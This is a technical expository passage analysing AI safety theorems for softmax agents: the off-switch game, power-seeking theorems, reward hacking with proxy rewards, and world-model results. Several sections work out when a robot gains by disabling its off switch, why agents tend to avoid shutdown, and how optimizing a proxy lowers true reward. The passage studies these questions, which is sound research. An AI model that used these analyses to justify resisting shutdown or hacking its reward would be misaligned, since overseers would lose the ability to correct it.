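For the earlier goal with rewards 1, 0.9 and 0, an agent that always picks A scores log 3, or 1.10, because softmax predicts its choices perfectly as the temperature goes to zero. An agent that picks at random scores 0. An agent that always picks B scores 0.23, because even at the best-fitting temperature of 0.46, softmax gives B a probability of only 42 per cent.

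Splitting probability evenly between tied options affects this score. If A and B are both worth 1 and C is worth 0, the limiting softmax policy gives A a probability of only one half. An agent that always picks A therefore scores log(3/2), or about 0.41, the same as one that alternates between A and B, because the goal explains why the agent avoids C but not why it picks A over B.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* proves that multiplying a goal's rewards by a constant does not change the score. In the single-choice case, the score stays the same because the fitted temperature changes by the same factor. The score is zero for anything the agent cannot influence, since every softmax policy is then uniform.

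Without a restriction on the allowed goals, almost any agent would look goal-directed. An agent that always picks B gets the full 1.10 for the goal "pick B", and a similar goal exists for any policy. MEG avoids this by allowing only goals defined over variables other than the agent's actions, such as the states it reaches. The paper tests the measure on small decision processes and leaves for future work its application to goals defined over the internal states of neural networks.

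### A robot that can disable its off switch

Softmax can also model a person supervising a machine. In the off-switch game, a robot is designed to do what is best for a human but is uncertain whether a particular action would be. It can act immediately, which includes disabling its off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce the action and wait for the human to permit it or switch the robot off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proves that if the human decides without error, waiting is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better if, given the robot's beliefs, the action could be either good or bad.

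Suppose the action is worth 2 with probability 0.8 and −1 with probability 0.2, and the human knows which. Acting at once is worth 1.4 on average. A human who chooses without error permits the action only when it is worth 2, so waiting is worth 1.6 on average.

If the human is a softmax chooser with temperature τ, she permits an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/τ)), so she sometimes blocks good actions and permits bad ones.

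| Human's temperature τ | Permits the good action | Permits the bad action | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 1.600 |
| 0.25 | 99.97% | 1.8% | 1.596 |
| 0.5 | 98.2% | 11.9% | 1.547 |
| 0.885 | 90.6% | 24.4% | 1.400 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 26.9% | 1.355 |
| 2 | 73.1% | 37.8% | 1.094 |

The robot should therefore wait if the human's temperature is below about 0.885 and act at once if it is higher. Waiting is better by 0.2 when the human makes no errors, and it remains better at low temperatures because errors there reduce this advantage by only an exponentially small amount.

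A robot that is certain the action is good has no margin for human error, because waiting for an exact human and acting immediately are both worth 2. At any positive temperature, the human sometimes blocks the action, so waiting is worth less than acting, and the theorem that waiting is never worse fails for this robot.

Even slight doubt about whether the action is good restores a range of temperatures at which waiting is better. If the probability that the action is bad is 1 per cent instead of 20 per cent, waiting is better below a temperature of 0.37. If the probability is one in a million, the threshold is still 0.14, although the robot then gains at most a millionth by waiting. The size of the possible harm has a larger effect. If the bad outcome has a probability of 1 per cent but causes a loss of 100 instead of 1, waiting is better up to a temperature of about 32, partly because a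 softmax human rarely permits something so harmful.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

σ² × (average slope of the permission curve) − |μ| × (probability of a correction).

The slope measures how quickly the human's probability of allowing the action rises with the action's value. A correction is a decision that differs from what the robot would have done alone. The second term is what the robot would lose if corrections were independent of U. With σ = 1 and μ = 0.1, waiting is better up to a temperature of about 5. If μ is zero, waiting is better at every temperature.

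"The Off-Switch Game" gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler's decisions are close to random, so the car should not give the toddler an off switch. A designer could make a robot wait more often by making it less certain than the evidence justifies, but in the paper's simulations this made the robot less useful, and the loss grew with the number of available actions.

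A wrong temperature was harmless for ranking policies, but it matters in this game because the robot already has beliefs about U in fixed units, so the error is no longer just a change of scale. If the human's temperature is 0.5 but the robot assumes it is 1, the robot acts at once and loses 0.147. If the robot makes the opposite mistake, it waits when it should have acted and loses 0.045.

### Objections to the game's assumptions

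The threshold of 0.885 depends on treating the human's noise as error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) instead models the human as a rational player whose utility is drawn at random before the game starts, which can produce the same permission probabilities. If the random part reflects something the human wants and the robot cannot see, following her decision is right even when it looks like a mistake. In that case, waiting is worth 1.76 at τ = 1, compared with 1.36 if the noise is error, and at every temperature it is better than acting. The robot would therefore have to know what the noise represents.

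*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) raises another objection by dropping the assumption that the human sees everything relevant. Suppose a private test has shown the robot that its action is good. The human doesn't know about the test and sees only a warning light, which comes on for every bad action and for 10 per cent of good ones. When the light is on, the action is bad with probability 0.71, so an exact human switches the robot off. Waiting is therefore worth 1.8 to the robot, while acting is worth 2. Reducing the human's noise would not remove this loss, because it comes from her missing information.

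*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* proves that a robot that observes everything the human observes has no incentive to wait, while a robot can always safely wait for a fully informed human who makes no errors. When both have only partial information, however, giving the human more information or the robot less can make the robot less willing to wait.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that in their game the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. Suppose a test would show for certain whether the action is good, with no loss of utility. Disabling the switch and running the test is worth 1.6, the same as waiting for a human who makes no errors and more than waiting for one who makes any. At τ = 0.5, the robot would still prefer to wait if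 running the test reduced utility by more than 0.053.

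## Theorems about optimal policies: power-seeking and reward hacking

Some well-known results about AI risk concern either exact maximizers or the set of all possible policies. One group of theorems implies that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown, and another implies that almost any imperfect reward function can be hacked. Trained systems usually choose with some randomness, so it matters which of these conclusions still hold when softmax replaces argmax.

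### Optimal policies and open options

Stephen Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and others have argued that agents with very different goals would all seek resources and resist being switched off, because doing so helps with almost any goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned part of this argument into theorems about decision processes.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines the power of a state as, roughly, the average value that an optimal agent can get from there across many possible reward functions. Suppose that the reward of each outcome is independent and equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. A state that leads to only one outcome has a power of 1/2. A state that lets the agent choose between two outcomes has a power of 2/3, because that is the average of the larger of two such rewards.

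The theorems also cover other distributions of rewards, because they compare each reward function with its own reorderings. Suppose going left leads to one outcome, going right leads to a choice of two, and the three outcomes are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 in some order. Left is optimal in the two orders where its outcome is worth 1, and right is optimal in the other four. Turner and colleagues prove that if the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, the first action is optimal under at least as many reorderings as the second, which is what "tend to" means in their title.

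A similar theorem applies to agents that maximize average reward over an unlimited future. For any given state where such an agent can remain forever, most reorderings make it optimal to end up somewhere else. Decision processes often represent shutdown as a state that the agent cannot leave, so these agents tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, for example, letting a ghost catch the player leads straight to one "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of other possibilities open.

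An action that leads to more power is not always more likely to be optimal. In one example, one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and the other to a state with power 2/3. The first action is optimal with probability only 1/3, because for most reward functions the extra option it offers is not worth the detour.

### Retargetable decision rules

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) show that the argument does not require optimality. They consider any decision rule that takes a parameter, such as a list of rewards, and gives the probability of each outcome. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. The rule is n-retargetable from A to B if there are n ways of rearranging the parameter that meet three conditions:

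- Each rearrangement turns any parameter that makes A more likely than B into one that makes B more likely than A.
- The rearranged parameters are still allowed inputs.
- Different rearrangements never produce the same parameter, even when they start from different ones.

For such a rule, the reorderings that favour B outnumber those that favour A by at least n to 1. The proof is a counting argument, which softmax can illustrate. At τ = 0.2, with 1 on the left and 0.5 and 0 on the right, the agent goes left 92 per cent of the time. Swapping the 1 with the 0.5 gives the first outcome on the right a probability of 92 per cent, and swapping the 1 with the 0 does the same for the second. The other order that favours left also produces two orders that favour right, and all four are different, so the orders that favour right outnumber those that favour left by two to one.

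This works at every temperature because the softmax probabilities depend only on the rewards, so swapping the rewards of two outcomes also swaps their probabilities. If left had more than half the probability before the swap, an outcome on the right has more than half afterwards. Turner and Tadepalli prove the same for many other rules, including choosing the worst outcome, choosing at random among all outcomes above a threshold, and taking the best of a random sample. A rule that goes left whatever the rewards are is not retargetable.

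### How much depends on optimization

Softmax chooses each of the three outcomes with an average probability of one third over the six reorderings. The agent therefore goes right two thirds of the time on average, whatever the temperature. The last column of the table shows the chance that it goes right in all of ten separate runs with the same rewards, again averaged over the reorderings.

| Temperature τ | Right, if left is worth 1 | Right, if left is worth 0.5 | Right, if left is worth 0 | Average | Right in all ten runs |
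|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 49.4% | 69.3% | 81.4% | 66.7% | 5.1% |
| 0.2 | 8.2% | 92.5% | 99.4% | 66.7% | 46.5% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

The theorem counts reorderings instead of averaging probabilities, and by that measure noisier agents tend more strongly to go right. Above a temperature of about 1.04, right is more likely than left in all six orderings, compared with four at lower temperatures.

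The theorem still applies to agents with added noise, which one could call robustness, but it also holds for pure chance, so it cannot show that optimization causes the tendency. At infinite temperature, the agent goes right two times in three only because two of the three outcomes are on the right. Optimization makes the choice consistent across runs. If going left means shutdown, a random agent will probably shut down within a few runs, while an exact maximizer that prefers an outcome on the right never will.

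How often the agent goes right by pure chance also depends on what it randomizes over. If it applies softmax to the two directions, valuing each by the best outcome it leads to, it goes right half the time at infinite temperature, 57.7 per cent of the time at τ = 1 and two thirds of the time at zero temperature, so in this version the tendency to go right comes from optimization. An agent with an entropy bonus at each step behaves like the first version, because it in effect randomizes over complete routes. Turner and Tadepalli compare randomizing over directions to turning a steering wheel at random, and randomizing over outcomes to driving to a randomly chosen destination.

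They show that this difference between decision rules can reverse a prediction about whether an agent will try to survive. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts on a platform with five possible actions. Suppose the player dies unless the first action is to climb down a ladder. An agent that chooses by the rewards of the actions themselves tends to pick one of the other four and die, while an agent that chooses by the rewards of later outcomes tends to climb down, because survival makes many more outcomes possible.

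Noise can also change which states give an agent power. A theorem in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends results about power-seeking from optimal policies to ε-optimal ones, whose value is at most ε below the best possible. But a softmax agent with many actions may fall short of the best value by much more than the difference in power between two states. Turner and colleagues describe such a process with an astronomical number of actions, though a million is enough to show the effect. In the room on the left, half of the actions lead to one outcome and half to another. In the room on the right, one action leads to a third outcome, one to a fourth, and all the others to a fifth.

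With uniformly distributed rewards, an optimal agent has a power of 2/3 in the left room and 3/4 in the right room. A softmax agent with a temperature of 0.1 almost never picks either of the two rare actions, so its average reward is about 0.65 in the left room and 0.50 in the right. It does better in the right room only at temperatures below about 0.03. Applying a theorem about optimal policies to this agent would therefore give the wrong answer about which room gives it more power.

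### Trained agents

Turner and Tadepalli also treat a training process as a decision rule that takes a reward function and produces a policy. The learning algorithm DQN never learned to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so rewards placed elsewhere could not affect what it learned. Go-Explore, an algorithm that explores much further, can learn to reach different outcomes when the rewards change. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable algorithms are generally more retargetable. If so, capability matters because changing the reward can make a more capable agent pursue a larger number of distant outcomes, even though the counting argument does not require an optimizer.

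Turner and colleagues warn that learned policies are rarely optimal and that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. They also note that giving every reordering equal weight may be unrealistic, because designers try to choose good reward functions. Turner and Tadepalli add an argument Turner had made separately, that rewards change a network during training but the trained network need not pursue reward in new situations.

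*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) responds to some of these doubts by considering the goals an agent might have learned. Its training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour during training was optimal. For example, an agent trained on a game where the coin is always at the end of the level may have learned to reach the coin or to reach the end, and only a level with the coin somewhere else can distinguish the two.

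They assume that training picks a goal from this set at random, and then place the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or continue. Swapping rewards among states the agent never saw in training gives another goal in the set. If the agent would shut down under some goal, swapping the shutdown reward with that of a state it can keep revisiting makes continuing the better choice, because the agent can collect the larger reward many times. With n such states, at least n goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown for every one that leads it to shut down.

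The exchange works only if the agent can collect enough of the revisited reward before discounting shrinks it. With a discount factor of 0.9, any state the agent can reach within 22 steps and then stay in is close enough. The proof also assumes that rewards are never negative and that the agent cannot return to a state it saw in training. It assumes without proof that exchanging rewards among unseen states leaves the agent's behaviour in training optimal. This could fail if the agent could have reached one of those states during training and the exchange made that state worth visiting.

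Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent acts optimally for the goal it has learned, but their argument also applies to an agent that uses softmax over its action values. If such an agent is more likely to shut down than to continue, it must value shutdown above every alternative. The same exchange then makes it more likely to continue. The assumption of a random goal is harder to defend, because training methods may favour some compatible goals over others.

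*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out that in many situations an agent's options cannot be ranked by any relevant notion of power, so theorems about power-seeking do not help predict what the agent will do. It argues that the theorems are more informative when an agent could gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

### Proxy rewards that never mislead

Designers often train an agent on a proxy reward, which approximates what they want. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when a proxy is safe to optimize. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if switching between policies in the set can raise the expected return under one function while lowering it under the other.

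Suppose three actions have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 and proxy rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0. The proxy ranks the actions correctly, so if the agent has to pick a single action, switching to one with a higher proxy reward always raises the true reward. Now suppose the agent starts with a policy that picks the first action 60 per cent of the time and the third 40 per cent. Both the true and the proxy reward average 0.6. Always picking the second action instead raises the proxy reward to 0.9 but lowers the true reward to 0.5.

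The problem arises because a mixed policy's value is the average of its actions' values. Under the true reward, the second action is as good as a 50-50 mix of the first and third, but under the proxy it is as good as a 90-10 mix. The proxy wrongly ranks every mix between these two below the second action. It avoids all such errors only if it treats every policy as equally good or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does.

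Skalse and colleagues prove this for every finite decision process and any set of policies that includes all small changes to some policy. Considering only policies with nearly the highest proxy reward does not avoid the problem. In the example, a policy that picks the first action 99 per cent of the time and the third 1 per cent has a proxy reward of 0.99 and a true reward of 0.99. A policy that picks the first action 95 per cent of the time and the second 5 per cent has a higher proxy reward, 0.995, but a lower true reward, 0.975. The theorem also applies to nearly deterministic policies.

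For a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones, a proxy reward can ignore some differences in true reward and still be safe. Suppose a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, each with a true reward of 1. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the first two rooms is safe because it never ranks a policy above one with a higher true reward. Rewarding only the first room is unsafe, since that proxy ranks cleaning the first room alone above cleaning the other two.

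### Cooling a softmax policy on the proxy

The theorem applies to the set of all softmax policies, since every policy that gives all actions positive probability is a softmax policy for some rewards. But an agent with one fixed proxy reward reaches only a small part of this set as its temperature falls. In the example, it never reaches the 60 to 40 mix, because it always picks the second action more often than the third.

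Lowering the temperature on this proxy in fact never lowers the true reward. Write s(a) for the true reward of action a and r(a) for its proxy reward. As the precision 1/τ rises, the average true reward changes at the rate

Σ p(a)p(b)(s(a) − s(b))(r(a) − r(b)),

where the sum runs over all pairs of different actions, each counted once. If the proxy ranks the actions in the same order as the true reward, the two differences in each term never have opposite signs, so the sum cannot be negative. The same argument works with any reference policy, including one close to the 60 to 40 mix.

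The last column of the table shows what happens if the proxy instead exchanges the top two actions, valuing them at 0.9 and 1.

| Temperature τ | Proxy reward | True reward | True reward with proxy 0.9, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 0.633 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.798 | 0.639 | 0.618 |
| 0.2 | 0.958 | 0.808 | 0.686 |
| 0.05 | 0.988 | 0.940 | 0.560 |
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.500 |

With the second proxy, the true reward reaches a maximum of about 0.69 at a temperature of 0.29, then falls as the temperature is lowered further. The agent first learns to avoid the third action, which raises the true reward, and then learns to prefer the second action to the first, which lowers it. Skalse and colleagues describe published experiments in which the true reward similarly rose with the proxy at first and then suddenly collapsed.

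The guarantee for the first proxy depends on the training method. Exact natural policy gradient follows the same path as cooling, so it has the same guarantee in a single choice. Ordinary gradient ascent can break the guarantee because it favours actions that are already common. For example, if the proxy rewards are 1, 0.99 and 0 and the policy starts with probabilities of 4, 95 and 1 per cent, the first updates move probability from the first and third actions to the second, which lowers the true reward.

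Chance in the environment can also remove the guarantee. Suppose a risky action leads to the first outcome with probability 0.6 and the third otherwise, while a safe action always leads to the second. The original proxy values the safe action at 0.9 and the risky one at 0.6, but the safe action's true value is 0.5 and the risky one's is 0.6. A softmax agent's average true reward is 0.55 at infinite temperature and falls to 0.5 as the temperature approaches zero. Because the risky action's outcome is random, even a deterministic policy can produce the 60 to 40 mix that the proxy ranks wrongly.

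Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict and that a hackable proxy does not always lead to hacking. They assume nothing about the path training takes, because nobody can reliably predict it. They conclude that learned reward functions are almost certainly hackable, and recommend training a policy on them in a controlled setting and checking it before deployment.

### A base policy as the threshold

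*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking by the result of optimization. The proxy must be correlated with the true reward under a base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy, and the proxy is hackable if an optimal policy for it does so. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition.

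Under this definition, whether a proxy is hackable can depend on the temperature. One example uses the proxy with values 0.9, 1 and 0 and a base policy that picks the three actions 60, 0.1 and 39.9 per cent of the time, respectively. The correlation between the proxy and the true reward is above 0.99, because the base policy almost never picks the second action, which the proxy overvalues. An exact maximizer of the proxy always picks that action, so the true reward falls from 0.6 to 0.5 and the proxy is hackable.

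With a KL penalty towards the base policy, the true reward instead rises to 0.998 at τ = 0.1 and is still 0.90 at τ = 0.02. It falls below the base policy's true reward only when τ is under about 0.013. The conclusion about the exact maximizer is correct but does not apply to an agent with a larger penalty. The penalty helps here because the proxy's error is small and the base policy rarely takes the action that the proxy overvalues. The penalty can fail when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed.

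### Theorems with a regret bound

A theorem can also assume that an agent performs nearly as well as an optimal one, with its regret (the amount by which it falls short) below some bound. In the three-action example with proxy rewards 1, 0.9 and 0, any policy within 0.01 of the highest proxy reward has a true reward of at least 0.95. The proxy still misranks some of these policies, but the possible loss is small. Such a theorem applies to a softmax agent if the agent's regret is small enough, and for a single choice among n actions that regret is at most τ log n.

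Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a theorem of this kind. They study agents that receive goals made up of a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal with up to n subgoals, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They prove that anyone who knows the agent's policy can then work out the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another. If the true probability is P, the error is at most

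√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 1/2, an agent with δ = 0.5 and goals of up to 101 subgoals reveals the probability to within 0.1.

The method is to give the agent a choice between two incompatible subgoals and observe which one it pursues. For example, one could ask it to operate a machine 100 times and succeed either more than 60 times or at most 60 times, with a different first action for each subgoal. Its choice shows which result is more likely. Repeating the question with other thresholds gives an estimate of the machine's success rate.

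The proof assumes a deterministic policy, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to stochastic agents and partially observed environments. A sufficiently capable agent therefore has to learn about its environment even if it randomizes. The theorem applies to a softmax agent only if the agent meets the performance requirement, which a low temperature does not guarantee.

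One obstacle is that the requirement is relative to the best possible chance of success, while softmax probabilities depend on absolute differences. An agent that applies softmax to chances of success at τ = 0.05 almost never picks a useless action over one that is certain to succeed. If the better action succeeds only one time in a thousand, the same agent picks it only 50.5 per cent of the time. Its chance of success is then about half the best possible, so δ must be at least about 0.495.

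Errors also add up over long goals. If each step requires one particular action and the agent gets each step wrong 1 per cent of the time, it completes 100 steps 37 per cent of the time and 1,000 steps less than once in 20,000 attempts. As a rough guide for this agent and P = 1/2, the formula gives a best guarantee of about 0.12 error, for goals of about 100 steps. Goals longer than that make the guarantee worse, because the agent's higher failure rate outweighs the extra information.

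Experiments by Richens and colleagues suggest that the method can work even when an agent does not meet the requirement. They trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and their error was smaller for agents that could handle longer goals at low average regret. This is encouraging for softmax agents that fail only on unusually hard goals, although the environment was very small.

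Richens and colleagues also prove that the policy of an optimal agent whose goals depend only on the next state sets no useful limits on the transition probabilities. This result fails at every positive temperature if the agent applies softmax to the true chances of success and an observer knows the temperature. At τ = 1, if such an agent picks one action 69 per cent of the time and another 31 per cent, the first action's chance of success must be 0.8 higher than the second's, and so at least 0.8.
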